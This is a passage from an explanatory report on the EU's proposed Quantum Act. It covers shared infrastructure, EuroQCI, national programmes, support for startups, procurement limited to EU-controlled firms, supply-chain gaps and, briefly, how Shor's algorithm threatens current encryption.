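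Under the Act, a common platform would give companies and research institutes easier access to quantum computers, simulation software and other resources, as Netzwoche's *EU-Kommission legt Gesetz zur Förderung der Quantenindustrie vor* (2026) reports. GeekRadar's *Europe’s Quantum Act has a €50 billion target* (2026) also lists emulators. An emulator is an ordinary computer that calculates what a quantum computer would do, so researchers can find mistakes in a program before using scarce time on the real machine.

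Emulators soon reach their limit because each added qubit doubles the memory they need. An exact emulation has to store every weight of the quantum state, usually in 16 bytes each. Thirty qubits need about 17 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold, but 45 need more than 560 terabytes, which only a large supercomputer can hold. The machines in Poznań and Ostrava are therefore small enough for a laptop to emulate without their errors. A researcher would use them to study the errors of real hardware, since a laptop can do the calculations more cheaply.

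GeekRadar cautions that finding a machine on the platform would not give anyone the right to use it, because each facility has its own rules for allocating time. EuroHPC can open the EU's share of the machines it paid for, but not a computer that a national government or a university bought alone. If most of the best machines in Europe belong to national programmes, users could find them easily on the platform but wait a long time to use them, unless governments agree to reserve some time for users from other countries.

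### Testing sites and EuroQCI

A young company also needs somewhere to prove that its device works. GeekRadar gives the example of a firm that can measure a signal with a very sensitive instrument on its own bench. A buyer may want to see the same result at a facility the buyer trusts, and the firm may find no one to finance a production run until then. Shared testing sites in the EU would provide such a facility to companies from any member state. They would be much more useful if the other 26 member states accepted a test done in one, since otherwise a company might have to repeat it for every large customer.

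For communication, the main project is EuroQCI, the European Quantum Communication Infrastructure, which is meant to link governments and critical facilities across the EU by quantum key distribution. CADE's *EU seeks public input to shape upcoming Quantum Act* connected it with the planned law in 2025. Nearly all member states are building national networks, but these do not yet form a European network. IO+ reports that the Act would give EuroQCI "strategic status" and aim to interconnect it by 2031.

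Joining the networks is difficult because optical fibre loses light over distance. Good fibre lets through about 1% of photons after 100 km, about one in a million after 300 km and one in 10²⁰ after 1,000 km. Over 1,000 km, a source sending a billion photons a second would deliver about one every 3,000 years. Ordinary networks solve this with amplifiers, but an amplifier would have to copy the quantum state, which is physically impossible.

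Operators therefore divide a long route into short links joined by relay stations. Suppose Vienna shares one secret key with a station at the border, and the station shares another with Bratislava. The station combines the two keys bit by bit and sends the result to Bratislava, which uses its own key to recover Vienna's. An eavesdropper who sees only the combination cannot work out either key. But the station knows both keys, so anyone who breaks into it can read the messages. Every relay needs guards and secure equipment, and both countries have to trust it.

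A common European framework has its clearest purpose in this part of the Act. Two governments can run good national programmes for years and still end up with equipment that cannot exchange a key across their border. Somebody has to set a shared format, decide who protects the relay and pay for the last stretch of fibre, and both governments may regard this as someone else's job. Satellites can replace some of the relays, and a quantum internet could eventually replace them all.

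It is less clear whether EuroQCI deserves a large share of the money. Post-quantum cryptography needs no special fibre or guarded stations, and it can reach every user instead of a few hundred important buildings. The arguments for the quantum network are that someone may find a way to break post-quantum cryptography too, and that engineers would learn things they could use in later networks. Both are real reasons, but they justify a network for research and the most sensitive links better than they justify one that replaces ordinary encryption.

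### France's programme and the limits of alignment

Stanciuc cites France's €500 million PROQCIMA programme as an example of how member states have "largely run their own races until now". The programme is also a good test of what alignment would change. If France spent the full amount evenly on its five companies over ten years, each would get €10 million a year, or about €3.3 million in four months. That is 11 times the maximum a startup can receive in the same period from the first phase of the EU's grand challenge. Alice & Bob takes part in both, and PROQCIMA clearly has more influence on its plans.

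Germany opened its own call in April 2026 for two error-correcting quantum computers by 2030, HardverFokusz.hu reports. The EU has set a target for error-corrected machines for the same year. The three efforts overlap, and each has its own experts deciding which companies continue.

At a minimum, alignment could mean that France and Germany describe their programmes to the new board and carry on as before. It would be more useful for them to use the same tests. If France measured its companies in the same way as Germany and EuroHPC do, all three could see whether a French company was ahead of a German one or only ahead of its French rivals. Governments would keep their money and their choice of companies, but they could no longer call a company a leader without comparing it with others.

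The most ambitious version would open PROQCIMA to companies from other countries, or have France and Germany divide the types of hardware between them. This would remove much of the duplication, but France would be unlikely to accept it. The French defence ministry runs the programme, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. France also started the programme to have quantum computers of French design. Dividing the hardware would also be risky, because Europe would have only one team working on whichever type eventually wins.

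The EU has limited means to insist. Its budget provided only about 18% of the €11 billion in public investment that the 2025 strategy counted. Even if the EU doubled its contribution and governments left theirs unchanged, its share would be less than a third. Persuasion alone has not achieved much. The Quantum Flagship had a project to coordinate national strategies, which led to a common research and industry agenda in 2024, according to the Parliament's briefing, but Calarco's complaint about governments came two years later.

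Co-financing has worked better. When EuroHPC offered to pay half the price of eight quantum computers, 17 countries agreed to share the rest, so at least nine of them helped pay for machines in another country. If national governments had matched the EU's €2 billion on the same terms, common projects would have received about €4 billion of the €11 billion. Governments would still have controlled the other €7 billion alone, but €4 billion is enough to pay for shared facilities and a serious competition between companies.

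The sums in the EuroHPC example are small, however, at about €4 million per contributing country. The money bought eight modest machines in eight countries, which also shows what governments expect in return. Spreading the money this way does little harm at this stage, because it makes sense to try several kinds of hardware. But it would be a poor way to buy a machine with 100,000 physical qubits, which Europe may be able to afford only once or twice.

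EuroHPC has managed such a concentration with ordinary supercomputers. Finland hosts LUMI, one of the largest in Europe, and a group of other countries helped pay for it. But the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise built LUMI, so no government had to finance a rival to its own national champion. That problem is already visible with quantum computers. Poland's EuroHPC machine comes from an Austrian company and Czechia's from a Finnish one, while France, which has several manufacturers to choose from, is getting a machine from the French company Quandela. For a large European machine, France and Germany would have to pay for a computer that might be located in another country and built by another country's company. The Act could create the body to organise such a purchase, but both governments would still have to agree to it.

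## The proposal of 25 November: support for quantum companies

The Act's second pillar is for firms that have a device working in the laboratory but cannot yet make it reliably or in quantity. The Commission wants to offer them engineering help, shared production lines, contacts with customers and, for projects close to the market, a status that makes EU funding easier to get. This support is meant for a much wider group than an order for one large European machine, which would help the winning company and a few suppliers.

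### Innovation hubs and acceleration centres

The Act would create two kinds of support centre. A small number of innovation hubs would provide engineering help, equipment and training, according to Stanciuc. The Brussels Times' *EU Quantum Act to target encryption, supply chains, and new investment push* (2026) gives their full name as Quantum Technology and Innovation Hubs and describes them as a service for startups and small and medium-sized firms. Every member state would also have at least one acceleration centre. HardverFokusz.hu calls these "competence and acceleration" centres, which suggests that they would give advice as well as help young firms grow.

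There are good reasons to have only a few hubs. A refrigerator that cools chips to near absolute zero can cost around a million euros with its wiring, and few people know how to run one. Business Quarter's *Europe proposes Quantum Act and investment fund* (2026) notes that such equipment can be too expensive for a single business. A hub with clients from ten countries could keep its refrigerator busy, while refrigerators in 27 national hubs would be idle for much of the year.

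The case for a centre in every country is weaker if the centres are mainly for quantum startups. Skordas's figure of 78 startups is an average of fewer than three per member state, and some countries probably have none. Centres in those countries would mostly advise possible users, such as a port that wants to know whether a quantum computer could improve its schedules. In 2026 the right answer would usually be that it can't yet, which may save the port some money but doesn't bring quantum companies any orders.

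The centres could also become expensive. If each cost €2 million a year, which is an assumption, all 27 would cost €54 million a year, more than the Commission planned to spend on one pilot line.

### Pilot lines and design facilities

A physicist may need only one working chip for an experiment, but a manufacturer needs most of its chips to work. Suppose making a chip takes 200 steps, and a fault in any one ruins it. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, only 13% of the chips will work. If each succeeds 99.9% of the time, 82% will. On a pilot line, engineers repeat the same process on industrial equipment until they find the steps that fail. Several companies can share the line, so none has to build a clean room first.

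A company needs to know what a line can make before using it, so the operator supplies a design kit. The kit is a set of files containing rules, such as how thin a wire may be, and models of how each component behaves. Designers can use it to simulate a chip before paying for it. A design facility gives small firms access to the kits and to costly design software. Quantum companies need special versions of the kits because the usual models describe transistors at or near room temperature, and transistors behave differently in extreme cold.

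When the Commission opened its call for evidence, ERA Portal Austria (2025) listed "pilot lines and a design facility" among the Act's aims. According to RiEnergia, pilot facilities for quantum chips already exist under the Chips Joint Undertaking, so the Act could build on them.

IO+ reports that the Act would add a route from the pilot lines to full-scale production in quantum foundries, coordinated with the planned Chips Act 2.0. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. It needs steady orders, and a foundry for superconducting chips can't easily switch to making chips that guide light. The six pilot lines planned in 2025 are a sensible way to keep several types of hardware as options, but if Europe built six foundries, some would probably have very few orders.

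A new line also does not supply missing materials or components. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Quantum leaders back EU’s Quantum Act but flag gaps at Dublin conference* that quantum specialists, meeting a few days after the proposal, backed the Act but pointed to gaps in both.

### Finding a public customer

The Act would help startups and small firms reach potential customers in the public sector, Xinhua reports. They need the help partly because current EU rules generally let a public buyer require a yearly turnover of up to twice the value of the contract. A hospital that wants a €5 million scanner can therefore require its supplier to have yearly sales of €10 million, which excludes most quantum startups.

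Buyers also reasonably worry, as GeekRadar describes, about what happens when a part fails years after delivery. A startup that may not exist in five years can't give a convincing answer alone. It could bid jointly with a larger company that takes on the maintenance, or leave its designs and a stock of spare parts with a third party. An innovation hub could help set up either arrangement, which might be more useful to the startup than another introduction.

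The proposal includes a European Quantum Alliance, which would bring together manufacturers, possible commercial customers, universities and research organisations, according to Business Quarter. These meetings would lead to sales only if some participants have a budget for purchases. The European Quantum Industry Consortium wants governments to commit €300–500 million to purchases within six months of the Act's entry into force, and €7.7–12.3 billion over five years, IO+ reports. Even the lower five-year figure averages about €1.5 billion a year, more than all EU quantum startups raised from investors in 2025.

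An industry association has an incentive to ask for a lot, but orders have an advantage over investment because the company earns the money without giving up shares. Ministries, hospitals and computing centres would have to pay for these orders from their budgets.

### Strategic projects

Strategic projects are the Act's main instrument for building production capacity, the most expensive step. According to Stanciuc, they would have to be ready for the market. According to the introduction to the comments by Kettemann and colleagues, they would include infrastructure projects as well as industrial ones, and selected projects would be open only to companies that are under EU control or meet strict conditions. The Commission's 2025 call had also included research projects.

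Early reports on the Act leave open who would choose the projects and how they would judge whether one is ready. DIGITALEUROPE had asked for a board of governments, the Commission, industry and researchers with the power to select cross-border projects, so that countries would stop duplicating under-funded ones. The proposed Quantum Strategy Board would include only governments and the Commission, and would advise and coordinate. The Commission would therefore most likely make the decision, as it does under the Chips Act. Under that act, a company applies to the Commission for a similar status and has to show, among other things, that its factory is the first of its kind in the EU.

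Leaving companies off the board keeps them from judging their competitors. It doesn't remove the pressure from governments, each of which would like a strategic project of its own. Clear criteria would help, but "ready for the market" is hard to define for products that hardly have a market. If the test is too strict, support will go to companies that could have borrowed from a bank, and if it is too loose, the EU will pay for factories that make prototypes. A signed order from a customer would be better evidence than the company's own sales forecast.

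The European Commission suggested in its 2025 call that the status, which would not be a grant, could come with a "seal" from the planned European Competitiveness Fund to help projects combine EU and national money. The EU already has a similar label for research, the Seal of Excellence, which goes to applications that were good enough for an EU grant but did not get one because the money had run out. A national ministry can then fund the project without repeating the whole assessment.

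The EU treaties forbid most national subsidies that distort competition unless the Commission approves them, and a regulation cannot override the treaties. In June 2026 the Commission approved €76 million in German aid for QuantumDiamonds, a company that uses quantum sensors to find faults in ordinary chips, according to *EU clears EUR76M in German aid for Munich quantum chip-testing plant* (Hess, 2026). The money will support a factory in Munich for the company's testing equipment.

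So a rich member state can already help a quantum company build a factory. The status would make more difference for projects in countries that can't spare €76 million for one firm, and for projects that two countries share. But these projects also depend most on EU money, which nobody has yet agreed to provide.

In 2025 the Commission also considered faster permits for laboratories, pilot lines and factories, but it is unclear whether the status would include them. A startup that spends €1 million a month would save €6 million if faster permits let it open its plant six months earlier.

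### An invented example: a control chip

The company in this example and its costs are invented. Eight engineers leave a university in Porto to found a company based on a chip that controls superconducting qubits. Today's machines usually control qubits with racks of room-temperature electronics and at least one cable per qubit. A chip that works inside the machine's refrigerator could replace most of these cables, which would otherwise not fit in a machine with 100,000 qubits.

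| Stage | Support under the Act | Total cost | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prototype | Acceleration centre | €2 million | €1 million |
| Redesign and cold tests | Innovation hub | €8 million | €6 million |
| Pilot production | Design facility and pilot line | €10 million | €8 million |
| Testing and packaging plant | Strategic project | €60 million | €30 million |

The Portuguese acceleration centre helps the founders write a business plan and apply for a national grant. It has no equipment for testing the chip, so it sends them to a hub in another country. There they discover that the chip gives off too much heat. A typical refrigerator can remove about 1.5 watts at the temperature where the chip sits, and the chip uses 10 milliwatts per qubit, which limits the computer to 150 qubits. The hub's engineers help the company cut the chip's power use to 1 milliwatt per qubit, which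 raises the limit to 1,500 qubits. The hub pays for the tests, but investors have to pay the company's own designers for two years.

The EU's Quantum Grand Challenge would not help this company at this stage, because EuroHPC JU chose only makers of complete quantum computers for it, and the company makes only one part.

For pilot production, one of the lines that the Chips Act pays for may suit the company better than a quantum line, because the control chip uses fairly ordinary silicon transistors. The company and several other customers share a wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once, and each pays for part of it.

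Volume production then needs very little silicon. If each chip is 5 mm square, a standard wafer holds about 2,700, of which about 2,200 work. Each chip controls 32 qubits, so a 1,000-qubit computer needs 32 chips. One wafer therefore supplies nearly 70 computers, more than the 39 machines EU suppliers had in 2025. The company does not need its own chip factory, and a commercial foundry has little reason to want such a small customer.

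Testing is the expensive part. A computer with 100,000 qubits would need more than 3,000 of these chips, and each one has to be cooled and tested before it goes into the machine. Building ten such computers a year would require over 31,000 cold tests. The company therefore applies for strategic status for a €60 million testing and packaging plant, and Portugal and the EU agree to pay half.

Private investors still have to provide €45 million of the €80 million total, about three times what the average European quantum startup raised in 2025. They will want to see orders before they pay for the plant. The company sells to firms that build quantum computers, which are also waiting for orders, often from public laboratories. Help with public customers would therefore reach the company only indirectly.

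The European Commission wrote in its 2025 call that quantum startups also rely heavily on investors from outside the EU for their largest funding rounds. If an American investor took control in return for the last €30 million, the company could lose its place in the strategic project that the money was meant to complete. The planned equity fund is partly meant to give such companies a European alternative.

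### What the Chips Act has achieved

Much of this design comes from the EU Chips Act, which has been in force since September 2023. That act supports pilot lines, a design platform and a network of competence centres, and gives special status to certain new factories. In 2025 the Commission cited it as a precedent for pooling resources across member states.

The European Court of Auditors, which examines how the EU spends its money, published an audit of the EU's chip strategy in April 2025. It found reasonable progress on the strategy but thought the EU very unlikely to reach its target of 20% of the world market by 2030. The Commission's own forecast was a share of 11.7%, up from 9.8% in 2022.

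Part of the problem was that the Commission controlled little of the money. The auditors put expected funding under the Chips Act at €86 billion up to 2030, of which the Commission was responsible for about 5%. Governments and companies were to provide the rest, and the Commission had no mandate to coordinate national investments. In quantum technology the EU's share of public funding is larger, at about 18%. The Framework Initiative would at least give governments common priorities, though the EU still couldn't redirect their money.

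The auditors also warned that a few very large projects received much of the funding, so one cancellation could set back the whole sector. Three months later Intel gave up its plan for a €30 billion factory in Magdeburg, for which Germany had promised about €10 billion. Quantum projects are far smaller, so a failure would cost much less, but it could still do harm if the company were Europe's only maker of a particular component.

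The Quantum Act would copy the Chips Act's pilot lines and competence centres most closely, but none of this shows whether they work, because most had barely started when the auditors published their report. World market share is a poor way to judge them, since a centre could help a hundred small firms without changing it. The Commission could learn more by recording how long companies wait for a place on a pilot line and how many later sell what they made there. DIGITALEUROPE asked for regular measurements of this kind, covering both technical progress and use.

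The two laws differ on foreign companies. With the Commission's approval, Germany is contributing up to €5 billion to a Dresden factory led by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, because Europe wanted production skills that its own companies lacked. The Quantum Act would favour European owners, which is easier to justify because Europe has many quantum companies of its own.

Demand is a bigger difference. The Dresden factory will make chips for cars and industrial equipment, and three of its future customers, Bosch, Infineon and NXP, own shares in it. A quantum foundry would depend on orders from companies that each build only a few machines a year.

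## Public purchasing, supply chains and the test of EU control

Public computing centres, universities and ministries are the main buyers of large quantum computers in Europe, so the Act's limit on whom they may buy from would affect most of the market. *EU reportedly shuts China out of quantum procurement* (Chu, 2026), an article for a Chinese state newspaper, quotes the draft's key sentence from Reuters. Because quantum technology matters for security and the EU's autonomy, the Commission considers it necessary to restrict public purchasing to "products, systems and services that are provided by Union controlled entities".

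That sentence has the form of a recital, the part of an EU law that gives the reasons for it. The articles set out the duties, and published accounts differ on which purchases those duties cover and which foreign companies could still bid.

### Which purchases, and which bidders

In the widest reading, from Stanciuc's article on the 94-page text, public bodies could buy quantum technology only from EU-controlled companies or from partners the EU has approved through agreements with their home countries. Stanciuc's report on the launch, published a few hours earlier, mentions only "some" public contracts. The introduction to the comments by Kettemann and colleagues describes a limit on selected strategic projects, which outsiders could join if they met strict conditions.

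These accounts probably describe two different rules, one for companies that take part in strategic projects the EU supports and one for companies that win tenders to sell to public bodies. The Act could easily restrict both, with different exceptions for each.

The size of the exception for tenders matters more. Chu reports that bidding would also be open to companies from countries that have a reciprocal partnership with the EU or belong to the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, as the United States does. A senior EU official confirmed this anonymously in *欧盟耍小心机* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). In principle, only companies from member countries of that agreement would get the same treatment as EU-controlled ones. GeekRadar, citing the Commission's questions and answers, also reports that eligibility would depend partly on international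 commitments.

Most likely, therefore, a public body buying quantum technology under the Act could accept bids only from EU-controlled companies and from companies whose home countries have a suitable agreement with the EU. The official added that buyers could restrict a particular tender further if it raised security concerns. Stanciuc's account is compatible with this, since the WTO agreement is an agreement with the companies' home countries. IBM could probably still sell a quantum computer to a European university, although readers of Stanciuc's account could conclude otherwise.

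What counts as quantum technology is less certain. The draft mentions services, so a university that rents time on a quantum computer over the internet might have to follow the same rule as one that buys the machine. The Guancha report also lists medical imaging systems. Ordinary hospital MRI scanners measure a quantum property of atomic nuclei, so a loose definition would include them, and hospitals across Europe would then have to check who owns their scanner's manufacturer. A definition limited to newer devices would restrict the rule to fairly few purchases a year.

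GeekRadar reports that, besides ownership, buyers would have to consider supply, support over the system's lifetime, and compatibility with other equipment. These criteria could help a European startup less than the ownership rule does, because a large American company can more easily promise to supply spare parts in 2036.

### What the EU has promised its trading partners

The EU must already give most of this access to the other parties to the WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement, a treaty that only some WTO members have joined. There are about twenty other parties, including the US, the UK, Switzerland, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Israel. Each party opens a list of public contracts above a minimum value to companies from the others. For central governments in the EU, the minimum is about €140,000, far less than a quantum computer costs.

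The agreement also forbids treating one locally established bidder worse than another because of foreign ownership. A pure test of EU control would do this. If a German ministry excluded the German subsidiary of an American group from a contract on the EU's list, the US could start a dispute at the WTO.

An exception covers purchases that are indispensable for national security or defence. A navy could use it to buy a quantum clock for its submarines with little dispute, but a university would have a much weaker case for buying a quantum computer for chemistry this way. If governments used the exception for such purchases anyway, the United States could retaliate by closing its public contracts to European companies.

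Nearly all the countries with strong quantum computing companies belong to the agreement. The main exception is China, which applied to join in 2007 but is still not a member. In practice, the rule would mainly exclude Chinese companies.

Bidders from countries without a procurement agreement with the EU already have few rights. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in October 2024, in a case about a Turkish builder, that they cannot demand equal treatment, though a public buyer may still choose to admit them. Buyers would keep that choice under the general purchasing law that the Commission proposed on 9 September 2026, covered in Euronews' *European Commission proposes an EU preference in public contracts* (2026). Tao and Ma (2026), in *EU's procurement act reportedly targets China*, report that buyers could restrict or reject bids from countries outside the EU's agreements. The Quantum Act goes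 further because it would remove the buyer's choice.

Huo Jianguo of the China Society for World Trade Organization Studies told Chu that the exclusion is "outright discrimination". It does discriminate by nationality, but the WTO's general trade rules exempt goods that governments buy for their own use, so China would have a weak legal case. In June 2025 the EU had already barred Chinese companies from public contracts worth more than €5 million for medical devices, because Chinese hospitals favoured domestic products.

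### The test of control and its reach

According to Stanciuc, a company would count as EU-controlled only if no government, company or citizen from outside the EU controls it. Having a factory or head office in the EU would not be enough. For example, if an Indian physicist has lived in Munich for 15 years and holds 60% of the votes in a company they founded there, the company would fail the test unless the physicist became an EU citizen.

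EU funding programmes usually define control as the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company, directly or through other companies. Under EU merger law, an investor with only 30% of the shares can have such influence if it can veto the annual budget, the business plan or the choice of chief executive. A veto over winding up the company or changing its statutes does not count, because it only protects the investor's money. If the Act follows these definitions, whether a startup counts as EU-controlled could depend on a few clauses in its agreement with investors.

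The EU already applies a test of this kind to some of its own quantum funding, such as that for secure communication networks under the Digital Europe programme. It would be a larger change to apply the test to money from national governments, regions and universities, many of which have never had to trace a supplier's owners.

Stanciuc reports that the purchasing rule would also apply to subcontractors, so a French company could not win a contract and then pass the main work to a Chinese one. The Commission could also require certain critical parts to come only from EU-controlled suppliers. For all other parts, one imported part would not by itself decide whether a bid qualifies, according to GeekRadar. A computer with a Chinese power supply could therefore be acceptable, unless the Commission had listed power supplies as critical.

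A buyer would need to distinguish suppliers of parts from subcontractors. A firm that sells standard cables from a catalogue is normally a supplier, but a firm that designs the wiring for a particular machine may be a subcontractor, and the buyer would have to check its owners too. For a machine with 15 subcontractors, a small university could easily spend weeks on this. A public register of companies that have passed the test would save every buyer from repeating the work.

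### Three kinds of company

The table applies the test to the likely rule for tenders and to parts that the Commission reserves.

| Company | EU-controlled? | Could it bid for a quantum computer? | Could it supply a reserved part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German subsidiary of a US group | No | Probably | Probably not |
| EU startup with several US shareholders, none in control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU startup that one US investor controls | No | Probably | Probably not |
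| British or Swiss company with local owners | No | Probably | Probably not |

The answers in the last column are the least certain. If "the same treatment" for WTO partners also applied to reserved parts, American suppliers could provide those parts too, and the power would have little effect on anyone but China. The Commission would probably not need a special power just to restrict Chinese suppliers.

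In October 2025 the Basque government opened a centre in San Sebastián with an IBM quantum computer. IBM's Spanish company would fail the test of control, and Stanciuc says the same of all European subsidiaries of American and Chinese groups. But it could still bid to supply a similar machine as a company from a WTO partner, unless the buyer had a security reason to refuse. A Chinese group's Spanish subsidiary could not bid on that basis.

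For a European startup, investors' nationality matters less than their voting rights. Suppose four American funds hold 45% of a Dutch company between them, while the founders and European funds hold 55%. The company passes the test of EU control if the four act separately and have no important vetoes. If one of them then invests another €50 million in return for the right to choose the chief executive, the company probably fails, even though its engineers, factory and patents are still in Delft.

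Pasqal, a French maker of quantum computers, merged with an American investment vehicle and listed on the Nasdaq in August 2026. A month later it lost its place in a French defence programme, according to the Guancha report. A listing in New York does not by itself put a company under American control, since thousands of small shareholders may have no common influence. But France made its decision without waiting for the Act, and a government can be stricter than the Act when defence is at stake.

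Unlike the United States, Britain and Switzerland take part in Horizon Europe, which gives their companies access to research grants but not to public contracts. Their access to contracts comes from the WTO agreement and from bilateral agreements with the EU. The EU's trade agreement with the UK, for example, protects British-owned companies established in the EU from worse treatment when they bid. Switzerland has had its own procurement agreement with the EU since 2002.

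A company's Swiss address is weak evidence of who controls it. Zurich Instruments, which makes control electronics for quantum computers, has belonged to the German company Rohde & Schwarz since 2021. The American company IonQ took control of ID Quantique, a Geneva maker of equipment for quantum key distribution, in 2025. If the test considered only ownership, Zurich Instruments would pass and ID Quantique would fail. Zurich Instruments might still fail if the Act also requires suppliers to be established in the EU, as many EU programmes do.

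IonQ also bought Oxford Ionics, a British startup, in 2025. If a supplier were taken over in this way halfway through a ten-year maintenance contract, a European buyer that had to end the contract might lose the only engineers who can repair its machine. But if such contracts could continue, a foreign group could gain access to reserved contracts by buying the company that holds them. The simplest solution would be to let current contracts run and apply the test again to new ones, with an earlier exit for sensitive uses.

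### The parts and materials Europe lacks

In its 2025 call for evidence, the European Commission said Europe depends on outside suppliers for cooling equipment, lasers, control electronics and specialised materials. It also warned that foreign buyers could take over important European companies.

Cooling is a surprising item on this list, because the Finnish company Bluefors is one of the world's leading makers of refrigerators for quantum computers. The weakness is in the supply of helium-3, which the coldest stage of these refrigerators uses. This rare form of helium comes mostly from the decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons, and the US and Russia have been the main sources. Bluefors is worried enough about supplies that in 2025 it agreed to buy up to 10,000 litres a year from a company that hopes to mine helium-3 on the Moon.

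Silicon qubits have a similar problem. About 5% of natural silicon is silicon-29, whose nuclei behave like tiny magnets and disturb the qubits. Manufacturers therefore want almost pure silicon-28, and Russia was long the main source of it. Many lasers contain gallium, and China produces nearly all of the world's raw gallium. Quantum companies need only small amounts of these materials, so stockpiling is cheap, but mining and chemical companies have little reason to build European plants for them.

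An ownership test does little to help with such shortages. In 2023 Bluefors bought Cryomech, a company in New York State that makes the coolers for the warmer stages of Bluefors's refrigerators. Cryomech should now pass the test of EU control if Bluefors does. But American export law applies to goods made in New York whoever owns the factory, so the US government could still block a delivery to Europe. An American-owned factory in Ireland would fail the test, although an EU government might find it easier to keep that factory's products in Europe during a crisis.

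Mapping the supply chain, which Xinhua lists among the Act's aims, would therefore be more useful than the test. The European Parliament briefing, written before the proposal, described an option in which the EU and its member states would analyse the chain systematically together. To be useful, the map would have to cover both the companies that sell to quantum computer makers and those companies' own suppliers. If it listed only a refrigerator's Finnish manufacturer, for example, it would leave out the helium that the refrigerator needs.

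A minor stage of production can hold up a whole industry, as happened with chips for cars. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged most of the chips Nexperia made in Europe. Carmakers soon began to run short of parts that cost a few cents. Making the chips in Germany did not prevent the shortage, because they still had to go to China and back for packaging.

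With a good map of the supply chain, the EU could identify parts that need a second supplier. Suppose a machine needs ten critical parts, each from one supplier, and each supplier has a 2% chance of failing to deliver in any year. The chance that at least one part is missing is then 18%. If every part has a second supplier with the same risk, the chance falls to 0.4%. This assumes that the two suppliers fail independently, which isn't true if both are in a country that bans exports. The second supplier therefore has to be in a different country, but not necessarily in the EU. A Japanese laser would protect a French company from an American ban about as well as a German one would.

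Companies may be reluctant to disclose their suppliers and prices, which would be very useful to competitors. A hostile government could also use a list of Europe's weakest points. The EU could publish which parts are scarce without naming every company that makes or buys them.

### The dispute over European preference

The Commission's plans to favour European suppliers changed several times before November. Its 2025 call for evidence mentioned "buy European" clauses only as a possibility. Early drafts of another law, the Industrial Accelerator Act, included quantum in a list of technologies that companies would have had to develop and produce in Europe to qualify for public funding and contracts. By March 2026 quantum was no longer on the list, according to The Quantum Insider's *Leaked Draft Reportedly Shows Quantum Among Technologies Removed From EU Industrial Policy* (2026). The preference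 for European suppliers returned in leaked drafts of the Quantum Act in November, as Stanciuc reported on the day of the proposal.

The test came back in a different form. Under the Industrial Accelerator Act, it would have depended on where a company makes its product, while under the Quantum Act it would depend on who controls the company. A French firm that has its chips made in Taiwan would pass the new test but might have failed the old one. The change suits quantum companies, most of which buy parts from all over the world, but it does less to bring production to Europe.

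The Commission has a reasonable argument about security. Many quantum devices have military uses. A gravity sensor can find tunnels, and a large quantum computer could decrypt other countries' messages. A government that relies on a foreign supplier may lose access to repairs and software updates in a dispute. The US has restricted exports of quantum computers and some of their parts since September 2024, with exemptions for many allies.

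It also wants to create a home market. Tar reported in September that Skordas named public purchasing as one of the ways to help European companies grow. A company learns how to build better machines from the first ones it sells, and investors take it more seriously once it has customers.

But this argument is hard to reconcile with the exception for WTO partners. The strongest competitors of Europe's quantum computer makers are American, and they could still bid. Chinese companies appear to have sold few quantum computers in Europe, so excluding them would free up few orders today. Guo Guoping, a Chinese physicist who founded a quantum computing company, told Chu that Chinese equipment is competitive in performance and price. If that is right, the exclusion would deprive European buyers of a competitive option in future.

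Another senior EU official told 观察者网 that technological sovereignty does not mean self-sufficiency and that countries will depend on one another for a long time. That position fits the tender rule fairly well, but it fits less well with the power to reserve critical parts, which drew the clearest objections from people who otherwise support the Act.

At the European Quantum Technologies Conference in Dublin on 30 November, Cécile Perrault of the European Quantum Industry Consortium called the proposal "great" but objected to restricting critical components, Stanciuc reports. The consortium's members include European suppliers that would gain from such restrictions, so the objection carries some weight. Lene Oddershede of the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which funds a large quantum computing programme in Denmark, wanted more attention to quantum materials, several of which no one in Europe produces.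 Oddershede also thinks Europe is drawing its borders "a bit too tight", since it still depends on foreign chips and partners.

A slightly worse part can make a quantum computer much less reliable. If a company had to replace an American control unit with a European one, and the error rate per operation rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, the chance of completing 1,000 operations without an error would fall from 37% to 14%. The company would need almost three times as many runs to get the same number of correct results, and it would have trouble selling the machine outside Europe. Parts reserved for European suppliers would also need at least two good suppliers, or one company could set any price it wanted for its competitors.

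The Commission could avoid most of this by reserving a part only after the mapping has shown a serious risk and European suppliers have matched the foreign part's performance. Until then, stockpiles and a second supplier in a friendly country would give more protection for less money.

In 2025 DIGITALEUROPE recommended pre-commercial procurement, which can create early orders without a new test of ownership. A public body pays several companies to develop competing prototypes and drops the weakest after each stage. The EU treats this as buying research, which it has not opened to foreign bidders under the WTO agreement, so the buyer can require the companies to do the work in Europe. A group of hospitals, for example, could use it to develop a brain scanner and then buy the finished product in an open tender. A European startup that had spent three years building the scanner with them would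 have a good chance of winning.

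## The move to encryption that resists quantum computers

The Act's encryption rules cover ordinary computers and networks, so they would apply much more widely than the test of EU control, which would mainly affect quantum companies, their suppliers and the public bodies that buy from them. The Commission proposed the encryption rules because a large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that governments, banks and hospitals use today.

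### How a quantum computer would break today's encryption

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser and the bank's server need to agree on a secret key, even though anyone on the network may be listening. Public-key cryptography makes this possible. In RSA, one of the oldest methods, the bank publishes a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a private key that unlocks it. The public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who found the two primes could work out the private key, but the product usually has 617 digits, and no published method can factor such a number on ordinary computers in a useful time. Many newer systems use elliptic curves, which rest on a related mathematical problem.

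In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that solves both problems. To factor 15, for example, it uses the remainders left when the powers of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16 and so on) are divided by 15. The remainders are 2, 4, 8 and 1, which repeat in a pattern of length four. Raising 2 to half that length gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. Larger numbers need one more step of simple arithmetic, and sometimes a different starting number.

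For a 617-digit number, the length of the pattern can have hundreds of digits, so an ordinary computer would never reach the point where it repeats. A quantum computer can hold a superposition of all the powers and cancel the weights except those that reveal the length. An ordinary laptop can then use the length to calculate the number's factors.

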